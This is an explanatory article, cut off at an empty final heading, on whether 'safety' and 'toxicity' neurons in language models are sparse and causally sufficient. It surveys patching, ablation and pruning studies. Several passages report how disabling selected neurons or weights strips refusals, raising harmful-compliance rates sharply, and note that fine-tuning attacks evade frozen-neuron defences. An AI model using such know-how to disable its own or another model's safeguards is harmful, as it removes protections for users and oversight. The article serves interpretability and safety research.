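# How sparse and causally sufficient are the claimed toxicity and safety neurons in language models?

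## What does it mean to say that a behaviour sits in a set of neurons?

A toxicity neuron is a unit inside a language model that researchers believe causes abusive output. A safety neuron is one they believe causes safe behaviour, usually the refusal of harmful requests. Both terms come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. A localization claim is the claim that a behaviour comes from a particular, usually small, set of components. It combines several statements that can be true or false independently.

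A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It produces text by choosing one, appending it and repeating the process. A neuron can affect the model's behaviour only by changing those probabilities.

### Toxicity and refusal

Toxicity is a property of the text that a model produces. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured it in *RealToxicityPrompts* with the Perspective API, a commercial classifier whose makers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. They took 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had five models continue them. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of the non-toxic openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. So a model can produce toxic text even when nobody asks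 for anything harmful. The score is an imperfect measure of toxicity, because such classifiers overestimate it in text that merely mentions a minority identity.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful instructions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Phrase-matching cannot show whether an answer is harmful, so they also had a second model judge each response as safe or unsafe.

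A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without producing toxic language. For example, it may give polite, well-organised instructions for building a bomb, which a toxicity classifier may rate as non-toxic. A neuron that makes swear words more likely therefore does not necessarily play any part in refusal.

The literature mostly follows this distinction. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "toxic neurons" for those that encode harmful meaning and "safety neurons" for those that detect a harmful request and trigger refusal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) likewise describes safety neurons as carriers of refusal. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It scores how harmful whole responses are, whether or not the model refuses, so its safety neurons concern safe output in general.

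### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has 1,024 entries in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The stream starts as a representation of the token. Each layer takes the stream as input ("reads" from it) and adds its output to it ("writes" to it). Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on each token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into next-token probabilities.

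The neurons at issue here are the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. Take neuron number i in one such layer. It has a fixed input vector kᵢ, and the layer computes the dot product of kᵢ with the residual stream x, a number that is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A non-linear function σ, which presses negative numbers close to zero, turns this number into the neuron's activation mᵢ. The layer then multiplies a second fixed vector, the neuron's value vector vᵢ, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. For a layer with n neurons, the whole output is a sum:

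MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Training fixes the value vectors, so only the activations change from one token to the next. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading the formula as a kind of lookup, in which kᵢ matches a pattern in the text and vᵢ represents the tokens likely to follow it. If this holds for a given neuron, we can learn something about its role from its value vector alone, by checking which tokens the vector makes more likely.

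Most recent models use a gated version of the layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among them. A gated neuron has two input vectors, kᵢ and wᵢ, and its activation is the product mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x) × (wᵢ · x). The sum above still holds with this new mᵢ (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2024). However, the second factor can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another (Gerstner and Schütze, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). A neuron whose value vector points towards toxic words may therefore push the model away from them on some inputs.

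Gating also makes neurons harder to count. Zhao and colleagues treat each row of the two input matrices as a separate neuron, which counts every hidden unit twice and gives 1,060,864 neurons for Qwen2.5-7B. "Neuron row" is a better name for each of these rows. Under the usual definition, which counts each hidden unit once, GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 neurons (4,096 in each of 24 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 (14,336 in each of 32).

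### Directions

A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which the model represents, or seems to represent, a concept. The dot product of the stream at a token with the direction, once the direction is scaled to length one, measures how much of the concept is present there. There are two common ways to find a direction. Arditi and colleagues average the stream over harmful instructions and subtract its average over harmless ones. Yang and colleagues train a probe, a linear classifier that uses the stream to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, and take its weight vector as the direction. Their probes classified 91% to 96% of held-out comments correctly, depending on the model.

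Directions matter for claims about neurons because any number of neurons can write the same one. Call the direction d. Since the layer's output is a sum, the amount of d in it is also a sum:

d · MLP(x) = m₁(d · v₁) + m₂(d · v₂) + … + mₙ(d · vₙ)

Every active neuron contributes unless its value vector is exactly perpendicular to d, which is rare. One neuron that contributes 5 has the same effect on the stream as a thousand neurons that contribute 0.005 each, and later layers receive only the total. According to Elhage and colleagues, a feed-forward layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Its value vectors therefore cannot all be linearly independent, so different patterns of activation can in principle yield the same output. Attention layers and the initial token representations also write to the stream.

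Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, compute a refusal direction for each layer, measure how far each neuron writes along it while the model responds to harmful prompts, and define the highest scorers as safety neurons. The score is a sensible measure of contribution, but some neurons will score highest whether they supply most of the total or only a small part of it. Telling these cases apart requires intervening on the neurons.

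### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to see what the model does without it. This value is usually zero or the component's average activation over a dataset, and the choice can affect the result.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has in another run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" moves the answer towards "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. The other run can also come from another model. Chen and colleagues copy activations from a safety-trained model into a version without that training, at every token the second model generates.

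### The five parts of a localization claim

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes the procedure most localization studies follow. Researchers use a heuristic to pick a candidate location, record the model's activations there, change them, and check whether the behaviour shifts as expected. If it does, they count this as evidence that the behaviour is localized there. The conclusion such a result supports depends on which of five questions one is asking.

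Smallness concerns the size of the set relative to the model. A small percentage can still be a large number of neurons, since 1% of those in Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,600. A small set also may not be the smallest that would suffice, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who identify a set of components typically don't claim that it is.

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set removes or weakens that behaviour. Ablating any neurons is likely to cause some loss, because the model has less to work with. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore compare ablating the set under test with ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. They measure necessity as the difference in accuracy between the two, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

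A set of neurons is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces the behaviour when it alone is kept or supplied. To test the first, one ablates everything outside the set and checks whether the behaviour survives. To test the second, one patches the set's activations into a run or a model that lacks the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour appears. The second test is easier to pass because the rest of the network is still running and may produce much of the behaviour. Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

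Specificity means that the effect is particular to this set of neurons and this behaviour. Intervening on a random set of the same size should not have the same effect, and intervening on the chosen set should not do comparable damage to unrelated abilities. Li and Subramani measure specificity across tasks by taking the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own set and subtracting the average accuracy it loses when they ablate other tasks' sets. A difference near zero means that ablating the task's own set harms it about as much as ablating the others.

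A part can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor chip of an old games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking each time whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing a few others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because those transistors carry out simple operations, like parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and the other two did not. They seemed specific to one game because the study compared only three, and neurons can seem specific to refusal for the same reason when researchers compare it with only a few other abilities.

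Uniqueness means that no other set would pass the same tests. A random control does not establish this, because every random set might fail while some other well-chosen set succeeds. Wang and Veitch found that uniqueness failed badly for truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads (the units of attention layers). Earlier work had used probes to pick out 16 heads. Simple edits to those heads made answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads did much less. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. At the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads, but it was often just as effective at 16 random heads. They also tested 24 heads individually and found five that were each as effective as the full set, although none of the five had stood out in the probe results.

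A trained edit is a stronger tool than ablation because it can put a behaviour into a place that had no part in it before. The experiment therefore shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was there to begin with, but not that claims about toxicity or safety neurons are wrong. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had made the related point that a successful edit does not show that changing that component was necessary, or that it was the best place to intervene.

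### Why it matters

People want to do things with these neurons, and different uses rest on different parts of the claim.

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful, so several methods freeze safety-critical parameters while the rest of the model learns. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes these methods as effective at keeping baseline safety but says they make the model less adaptable. Freezing protects against a determined attacker only if the remaining neurons cannot learn to override the frozen ones, a demanding condition close to uniqueness. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which freezing the identified neurons did not generally prevent such attacks.

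Another use is editing. *NeST* (2026) trains only the safety neurons, on harmful prompts paired with refusals and benign prompts paired with helpful answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits the weights of such neurons to extend safe behaviour to languages with less training data. Chu and colleagues scale up the value vectors of their safety neurons together with the outputs of selected attention heads. Across six models, this raised the average share of safe responses under an automated jailbreak attack from 43.2% to 69.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by 1.7%. Editing can work even if other neurons would have served equally well, but specificity matters because changing neurons with many functions would damage the model elsewhere.

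Monitoring requires the least, because a detector needs only activations that reliably accompany harmful output, even if the neurons don't cause it. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of their safety neurons to predict, before the model writes anything, whether its response will be harmful.

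## How are these neurons found, and how few are they said to be?

Researchers usually look for safety neurons by scoring every neuron in a model and keeping those with the highest scores. The score may measure how much safety training changed a neuron's activation, or how much the neuron contributes while the model reads a harmful request. The researchers choose the cutoff, and published sets range from 50 neurons to 20,000. The percentage reported for each set depends heavily on what the study counts as one neuron.

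### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues look for neurons whose activation changes when a model is trained to be safe. They start with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, and train it to follow instructions by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 110,000 conversations between people and AI systems. They then make the SFT model safer with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They use about 42,500 pairs from HH-Harmless, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to draw harmful answers out of a model.

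The SFT model then answers 200 prompts, and both models process the resulting text. Chen and colleagues record every neuron's activation in each model at each token of the answers, about 40,000 tokens in all. If aᵢ(t) is the activation of neuron i in the SFT model at token t, and bᵢ(t) is its activation in the DPO model, the neuron's change score over T tokens is the root mean square of the difference:

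Sᵢ = √( [(aᵢ(1) − bᵢ(1))² + … + (aᵢ(T) − bᵢ(T))²] / T )

A neuron whose activation differs by 0.1 at every token scores 0.1. So does a neuron that differs by 0.2 at a quarter of the tokens and not at all elsewhere, because squaring gives large differences more weight. The score doesn't depend on whether the activation went up or down, or on the length of the neuron's value vector, so a neuron can rank high while adding little to the residual stream. The score also reflects everything else that DPO changed, such as the tone of the answers.

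A high score therefore only makes a neuron a candidate, and Chen and colleagues test the candidates with a method they call dynamic activation patching. They run the DPO model on the prompt and store the activations of the chosen neurons. They then run the less safe model on the same prompt, overwrite those neurons' activations with the stored values, and let everything else compute as usual. They append the patched model's predicted token to the text, run both models again, and repeat until the response is complete. Ordinary activation patching covers only one predicted token, which is too little to judge whether a response is safe.

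A separate cost model rates each finished response, with higher numbers for more harmful text. It gave 23.4 to a list of pranks to play on a senile person and −19.6 to a refusal to help steal an ambulance. Its ratings correlated at −0.77 with harmlessness scores from GPT-4, so the two judges mostly agreed. From the average costs one can calculate how much of the safety gain the patch recovers:

recovered share = (unpatched − patched) / (unpatched − aligned)

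Here "aligned" is the average cost of the DPO model. The share is 0 if patching changes nothing, 1 if it makes the model as safe as the DPO model, and above 1 if it makes the model safer than the DPO model. The share is a ratio of average scores, so 90% does not mean that nine out of ten harmful answers disappeared.

### How much of the safety gain the neurons recover

In the 2024 experiments, Chen and colleagues took the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores in each model. The version of the work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, puts safety neurons at about 5% of all neurons. It states that patching them restores over 90% of safety performance across several benchmarks, without influencing general ability. Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, an online summary of that version, gives the recovered shares behind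 the claim, in per cent:

| Patched model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 56 | 65 | 63 | 78 |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 101 | 101 | 76 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 71 | 63 | 134 | 103 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 90 | 80 | 74 | 75 |
| Gemma-7B, SFT | 96 | 84 | 79 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 83 | 81 | 68 | 83 |

BeaverTails consists of questions put to an assistant. RedTeam contains prompts people wrote to provoke harmful answers, HarmBench contains requests for specified harmful behaviours, and JailbreakLLMs contains prompts users designed to get around safety training.

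Only five of the 24 figures exceed 90%. The average over the four SFT models is 92.5% on BeaverTails, 86.5% on RedTeam, 80% on JailbreakLLMs and 74% on HarmBench, so the headline figure fits BeaverTails but is too high for the other three benchmarks. The 134% for the Mistral base model may be weak evidence about its neurons, because this kind of ratio becomes unstable when the aligned model is only slightly safer than the unpatched one.

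The low figures for the Llama-2 base model may partly reflect which models were compared to choose the neurons. Chen and colleagues usually compare the SFT and DPO models. When they instead compared the base and DPO models on the base model's own answers, patching the resulting 20,000 neurons lowered the base model's cost score on BeaverTails to −10.4, against −7.2 with the usual set. The new set worked less well than the usual one in the SFT model, giving −10.3 instead of −12.0.

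Neurons whose activation changed a lot matter more in this test than neurons whose activation changed little. According to Papernotes, equally large random sets of neurons recovered far less, with p-values from about 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁸. Chen and colleagues also patched successive blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking and found that the effect fell off rapidly.

The training method makes it easier for a small set of neurons to succeed. Chen and colleagues use (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns only factors that multiply activations. They apply it to the feed-forward layers, where it learns one factor per neuron. The aligned and unaligned models are otherwise identical, so copying the activations of all these neurons would reproduce the aligned model exactly. Developers more often train all the weights, including those in attention layers, in which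 case part of the safety gain could lie outside the feed-forward neurons. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The other feature is that the copied values come from a complete run of the aligned model, so the activation of a neuron in layer 25 already reflects whatever safety training changed in layers 1 to 24. Patching that neuron therefore brings in some of the effects of earlier neurons, even ones outside the set. This matters most in deep layers, which contain most of the top-scoring neurons in Llama-2 and Mistral. In Gemma, the top-scoring neurons cluster in the first and last layers. The experiment shows that the activations of about 5% of neurons can transfer much of the safety gain to another model, but not that those neurons produce the gain by themselves.

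Chen and colleagues checked which tokens the value vectors of the top-scoring neurons in Llama-2 promote and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, which have no obvious connection to safety. In contrast, the toxic vectors that Lee and colleagues (2024) found in GPT-2 promote offensive words. The case for calling Chen and colleagues' neurons safety neurons thus depends on the change score and the patching test.

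### Measuring what each neuron contributes

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) need only one model, a safety-trained chat model, to find the neurons. They define a neuron as any single row or column of a weight matrix, in attention or feed-forward layers, rather than as a hidden unit.

They measure a neuron row's importance for a query x by setting it to zero and seeing how far the output of its layer moves:

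importance = ‖h₋(x) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the normal output, h₋(x) is the output without the neuron row, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. Computing this separately for each row would be extremely slow. In a feed-forward layer, however, silencing hidden unit i removes exactly mᵢvᵢ from the layer's output, so the unit's importance at a given token is the size of its activation mᵢ times the length of its value vector vᵢ, and one can compute this for all units at once. For the attention matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues approximate the importance from the change in the attention pattern.

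A neuron row enters the safety set if its importance reaches a fixed threshold for every harmful query in a collection, usually of 200. Each additional query can therefore remove rows but never add any. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten queries gave 8,912 rows, 50 gave 4,825, 100 gave 3,594 and 200 gave 2,329. The number then barely changed, falling to 2,314 with 800 queries. This suggests that 200 queries are enough for this threshold, though a higher threshold would still give a smaller set.

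The selection uses no harmless queries, so it would also select a row that contributes strongly to every text the model reads, harmful or not. Any evidence that the rows serve safety therefore has to come from what happens when researchers disable them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did this in three chat models and measured the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with, judged by keywords in the output. Averaged over three sets of requests, the compliance rate rose from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 36.7% to 86.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. When they disabled the same number of random rows instead, the rates were 6.0%, 21.9% and 38.6%. Average accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by between one and three percentage points, and by a similar amount or less with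 random rows.

This is strong evidence that the models' refusals depend on the selected rows. But most of those rows are not neurons in the sense of hidden units. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of them belong to attention layers, which Chen and colleagues did not search. The locations also differ. Safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat almost completely broke down when only the selected rows in the first ten layers were disabled, whereas Chen and colleagues' top-scoring neurons in Llama-2 are mostly in deep layers.

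### Scoring single weights

The best-known earlier study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), worked at a still finer level, scoring individual weights, the numbers in a model's matrices. It took two scores from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller.

The first score, SNIP, multiplies a weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight and takes the absolute value. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a given correct answer, which for safety is a refusal of a harmful request. The score therefore estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The second score, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input and needs no gradient.

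A weight that matters for refusals may matter just as much for everything else the model does. Wei and colleagues therefore computed the scores on both safety data and general instructions, then removed the weights that ranked high for general use from those that ranked high for safety. Unlike the change score and the importance threshold, this method includes a check that the selected weights are specific to safety. It also adds a second cut-off, because researchers have to decide how many weights to remove as well as how many to select, and removing more leaves a smaller final set. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues put the final set at 3% of the model's weights.

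### Methods from 2026

More recent work mostly combines these ideas. *Who Transfers Safety?* first finds a separate set of safety neurons for each language and tests the sets by activating and suppressing them. It then looks for neurons that the sets share and describes this shared group as remarkably small. The shared group cannot be larger than the smallest set, and it can be much smaller. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared five languages, the sets for any two typically overlapped by less than 30%. A small shared group may be useful for extending safety training to new languages, but its size is weak evidence of how many neurons a refusal in any one language depends on.

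*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examines vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers first use a probe to select roughly a thousand candidate neurons. They then test each candidate on 250 harmful queries by replacing its activation with its average over safe queries, and measure the average change in the probability that the response begins like one of 17 stock refusals.

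The researchers apply the same treatment to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, sampled to match the candidates' distribution over layers. A candidate passes if its effect stands out from the spread of the controls' effects, after a correction that limits the expected proportion of false positives. They then repeat both stages to look for backup neurons, which take over when others stop working.

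This procedure sets a less arbitrary cut-off than taking the top 20,000, because the controls determine how large an effect must be. But it only tests whether an effect is distinguishable from the background. If most control neurons have almost no effect, a candidate can pass while changing the probability of refusal only slightly, so the number of neurons that pass is not the number needed to control refusal.

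### Shares of what?

Percentages of neurons, neuron rows and weights are different quantities, though papers often compare them directly. Chen and colleagues count hidden units in feed-forward layers. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 of these (11,008 in each of 32 layers), so 20,000 neurons make up 5.7%. The same number is 4.4% of the 458,752 in Mistral-7B and 2.9% of the 688,128 in Gemma-7B. "About 5%" is a fair description of the share in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

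Zhao, Zhang and colleagues variously describe their sets as under 1% of parameters, about 0.5% of neurons and 0.1% of parameters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, different denominators can explain much of the difference. The set contains 2,329 rows and columns of weight matrices, a number equal to 0.5% of the model's 458,752 hidden units. But the matrices that lead into and out of those units contain at least 917,504 rows and columns, even without the attention layers, so the set is at most 0.25% of the model's rows and columns. Each row or column holds 4,096 weights, so the set contains about 9.5 million of the model's 8 billion weights, or 0.12%.

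The count also includes some hidden units more than once. Zeroing the weights into a unit gives the same importance as zeroing the weights out of it, so if one set of weights passes the threshold, the other does too.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compare their 0.1% with the 5% of Chen and colleagues and describe both as shares of parameters, but the 5% is a share of neurons. Each neuron in Llama-2-7B has two input vectors and a value vector, which together contain 12,288 weights. The 20,000 neurons that Chen and colleagues identify therefore contain about 246 million weights, or 3.6% of the model. Measured in parameters, their share is about 36 times as large as that of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, rather than 50 times.

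The same conversion makes the set of Chen and colleagues similar in size to that of Wei and colleagues, whose 3% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million. But the two sets differ greatly in structure. If Wei and colleagues' 200 million weights were spread evenly, every hidden unit in Llama-2-7B would contain about 370 of them, so a behaviour can be sparse in weights and still involve every neuron in the model.

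At the low end of the range, *Perturbation Probing* reports a set of 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014% of the model's roughly 350,000.

| Study | Model | Unit | Size of set | Share of all such units | Weights in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | hidden unit | 20,000 | 5.7% | 246 million |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | single weight | about 200 million | 3% | about 200 million |
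| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | row or column | 2,329 | at most 0.25% | 9.5 million |
| *Perturbation Probing* | Qwen3-4B | hidden unit | 50 | 0.014% | 0.4 million |

### Sparse for what effect?

The figures of 20,000 and 50 neurons differ by a factor of 400, even though both are numbers of hidden units in models with almost the same total. The difference must come from how the researchers chose the neurons and what they required the neurons to do.

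Even within one study, the share of neurons said to matter for safety depends on how large an effect is required. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues disabled increasing numbers of their safety neurons and measured the rate of harmful answers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate jumped once 0.15% of neurons were disabled, but destroying the safety mechanism took 0.5%. Either figure could accurately be reported as the share of neurons on which safety depends. The two figures were 0.3% and 0.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 0.1% and 0.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral was less safe to begin with, complying with more than a third of the harmful requests before any neurons were disabled. A low figure can therefore reflect weak safety training as well as a compact mechanism.

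Chen and colleagues' change scores also require choosing a cut-off. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 neurons, about 0.26% of those examined, score above 0.1, while the set of 20,000 includes neurons with scores as low as around 0.035. A cut-off of 0.1 would have made the set look more than twenty times as sparse, but it would presumably have recovered less of the safety gain.

Chen and colleagues also ran their patching test on two rival sets of neurons, one chosen by a pruning-based method and the other by the method of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. According to Papernotes, these sets typically recovered between −10% and 30% of the safety gain. Neurons whose removal wrecks a model's refusals may therefore do little to make an unsafe model behave safely.

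Predicting harmful output takes fewer neurons than either. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of 150 safety neurons in Llama-2-7B, and it correctly predicted whether a response would be harmful in 77.8% of cases. With 1,500 neurons, it was correct in 79.4%. But classifiers trained on random neurons, drawn in the same numbers from each layer, reached 75.0% and 78.8%. Information about the coming response is so widespread that almost any small set of neurons is enough to make the prediction, so success with a few neurons is not evidence that those neurons are special.

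## Does it matter whether a neuron is set to zero or to its average?

Whether a neuron is set to zero or to its average can change which neurons appear to matter. Setting a neuron to zero removes everything it adds to the residual stream, while setting it to its average removes only the part that varies from prompt to prompt. A neuron that is strongly active on every prompt can therefore look essential when set to zero but irrelevant when set to its average. Among studies of safety neurons, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues score neuron rows by setting them to zero, whereas *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* uses each neuron's average over safe queries.

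### Four replacement values

Suppose neuron i has activation mᵢ(x) on prompt x and value vector vᵢ. An ablation replaces mᵢ(x) with another number r, so that the neuron adds rvᵢ to the stream instead of mᵢ(x)vᵢ. Four methods are common, and they differ only in r:

- Zero ablation: r = 0.
- Mean ablation: r = m̄ᵢ, the average of mᵢ(x′) over all prompts x′ in a reference set D.
- Resample ablation: r = mᵢ(x′) for a single prompt x′ drawn at random from D.
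- Optimal ablation: r = a*, the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the prompts x in D.

In the last line, M(x) is the output of the intact model, M(x; a) is its output with the neuron fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the mean and refine the value by gradient descent.

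In all four methods r is independent of the current prompt, so the neuron gives later layers no information about the prompt. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Adding random noise to the activation is only partial ablation, because the noisy value still carries some information. Counterfactual ablation, which patches in the activation from a matched prompt, is also partial, because the two prompts normally share all but a few tokens. Such pairs are easy to write for short template sentences but much harder for a broad behaviour such as refusal.

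Replacing neuron i's activation mᵢ(x) with r removes (mᵢ(x) − r)vᵢ from the residual stream, where r is 0 for zero ablation and the average activation m̄ᵢ for mean ablation. The two differ by m̄ᵢvᵢ, a vector that is the same for every prompt. This difference may be tiny for one neuron, but compared with mean ablation, zeroing 20,000 neurons also subtracts the sum of 20,000 such vectors, which don't necessarily cancel out.

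### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model. In deletion, later layers lose information about the prompt that the component used to supply. In spoofing, the replacement value supplies false information. It may be typical of a different prompt, so that the model treats the current prompt like that one. Or it may conflict with what the other components supply, in a combination that never occurred in training, so the model may not respond sensibly.

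Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. Since every total ablation deletes all of the component's information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any difference in damage between two such methods to spoofing. They also prove that optimal ablation never does more damage than the others. The damage from a random replacement value is an average of the damage from individual constants, so it cannot be less than the damage from the least damaging constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Any damage zero ablation does beyond that is therefore due to spoofing.

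Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. By this measure, spoofing typically accounted for almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older methods where suitable pairs of inputs exist. Its rank correlation was 0.59 with zero ablation, 0.83 with mean ablation and 0.91 with optimal ablation.

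These components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and the figures may be lower for single neurons. In a model without gating, such as GPT-2, a neuron's activation is close to zero whenever the pattern it responds to is absent, so later layers often receive that value. But when researchers zero thousands of neurons together, the model may never normally produce a state in which all of them are inactive. Li and Janson also note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's activation almost exactly. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination that the model would not normally produce, although this counts as spoofing only if it changes what later layers compute.

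### A worked example

Suppose two neurons, A and B, each add 0.5 along the refusal direction per unit of activation. A fires at 2.0 on harmful prompts and 1.9 on harmless ones. B fires at 1.0 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, so it clearly separates the two kinds of prompt, while A hardly does.

On a harmful prompt, A contributes 1.0 to the refusal direction and B contributes 0.5. The table shows how much of these contributions each ablation removes. The second row assumes equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

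| Replacement value | Value for A | Removed from A | Value for B | Removed from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 1.95 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean over harmless prompts | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean over harmful prompts | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes neuron A look twice as important as neuron B, while mean ablation over both harmful and harmless prompts makes B look ten times as important as A. Averaging over harmless prompts alone keeps that second ratio but doubles the measured importance of both neurons, and averaging over harmful prompts alone makes both look unimportant. A description of a mean-ablation experiment is therefore incomplete unless it states which prompts were averaged.

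Optimal ablation depends on the prompts in the same way. On harmful prompts alone, the best constants are 2.0 and 1.0 because they reproduce the intact model exactly, so neither neuron appears to matter. The reference set must include harmless prompts for the result to provide any evidence of how the model distinguishes them from harmful ones.

The effect of mean ablation also depends on which tokens go into the average. If a neuron fires at 3.0 on the last token of a 30-token prompt and at 0 on the others, its average over all tokens is 0.1. Replacing its last activation with 0.1 is almost the same as zeroing it. But if researchers compute a separate average for each position, and the neuron has the same activations on every prompt, the replacement value at the last token is 3.0 and the ablation changes nothing.

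Suppose that the model refuses whenever the two contributions add up to more than 1.1. The intact model reaches 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.95 on harmless ones, so it refuses only the harmful ones. Setting A to zero lowers the totals to 0.5 and 0, so the model refuses nothing. The refusals depend on A, but only because A adds a nearly constant amount that brings the total close to the threshold, so a fixed number could replace A without changing which prompts the model refuses.

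If B is set to its mean over both kinds of prompt, the totals become 1.25 and 1.2, and the model refuses everything. Researchers who tested only harmful prompts would see the model refuse them all and conclude that B was unnecessary, even though the model had lost most of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If B is set to its mean over harmless prompts, the totals are 1.0 and 0.95, and the model refuses nothing. The same neuron can therefore pass or fail a necessity test depending on which prompts are used to compute its mean, and researchers can see why only if they also check how the ablated model treats harmless prompts.

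Whether to use zero or the mean depends on the purpose. To test whether an attacker could disable refusals by deleting certain neurons, researchers should set them to zero, because that is what the attacker would do. To support a claim that the neurons detect harm, they need to show that the model depends on how the neurons' activations vary, and zeroing does not isolate this. Mean ablation can also cause spoofing, because the mean may be a value the neuron never takes on real prompts. Neuron B, for example, never fires at its mean of 0.5. The same choice arises when researchers remove a whole direction, which sets the residual stream's component along it to zero.

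### What zeroing adds to the result

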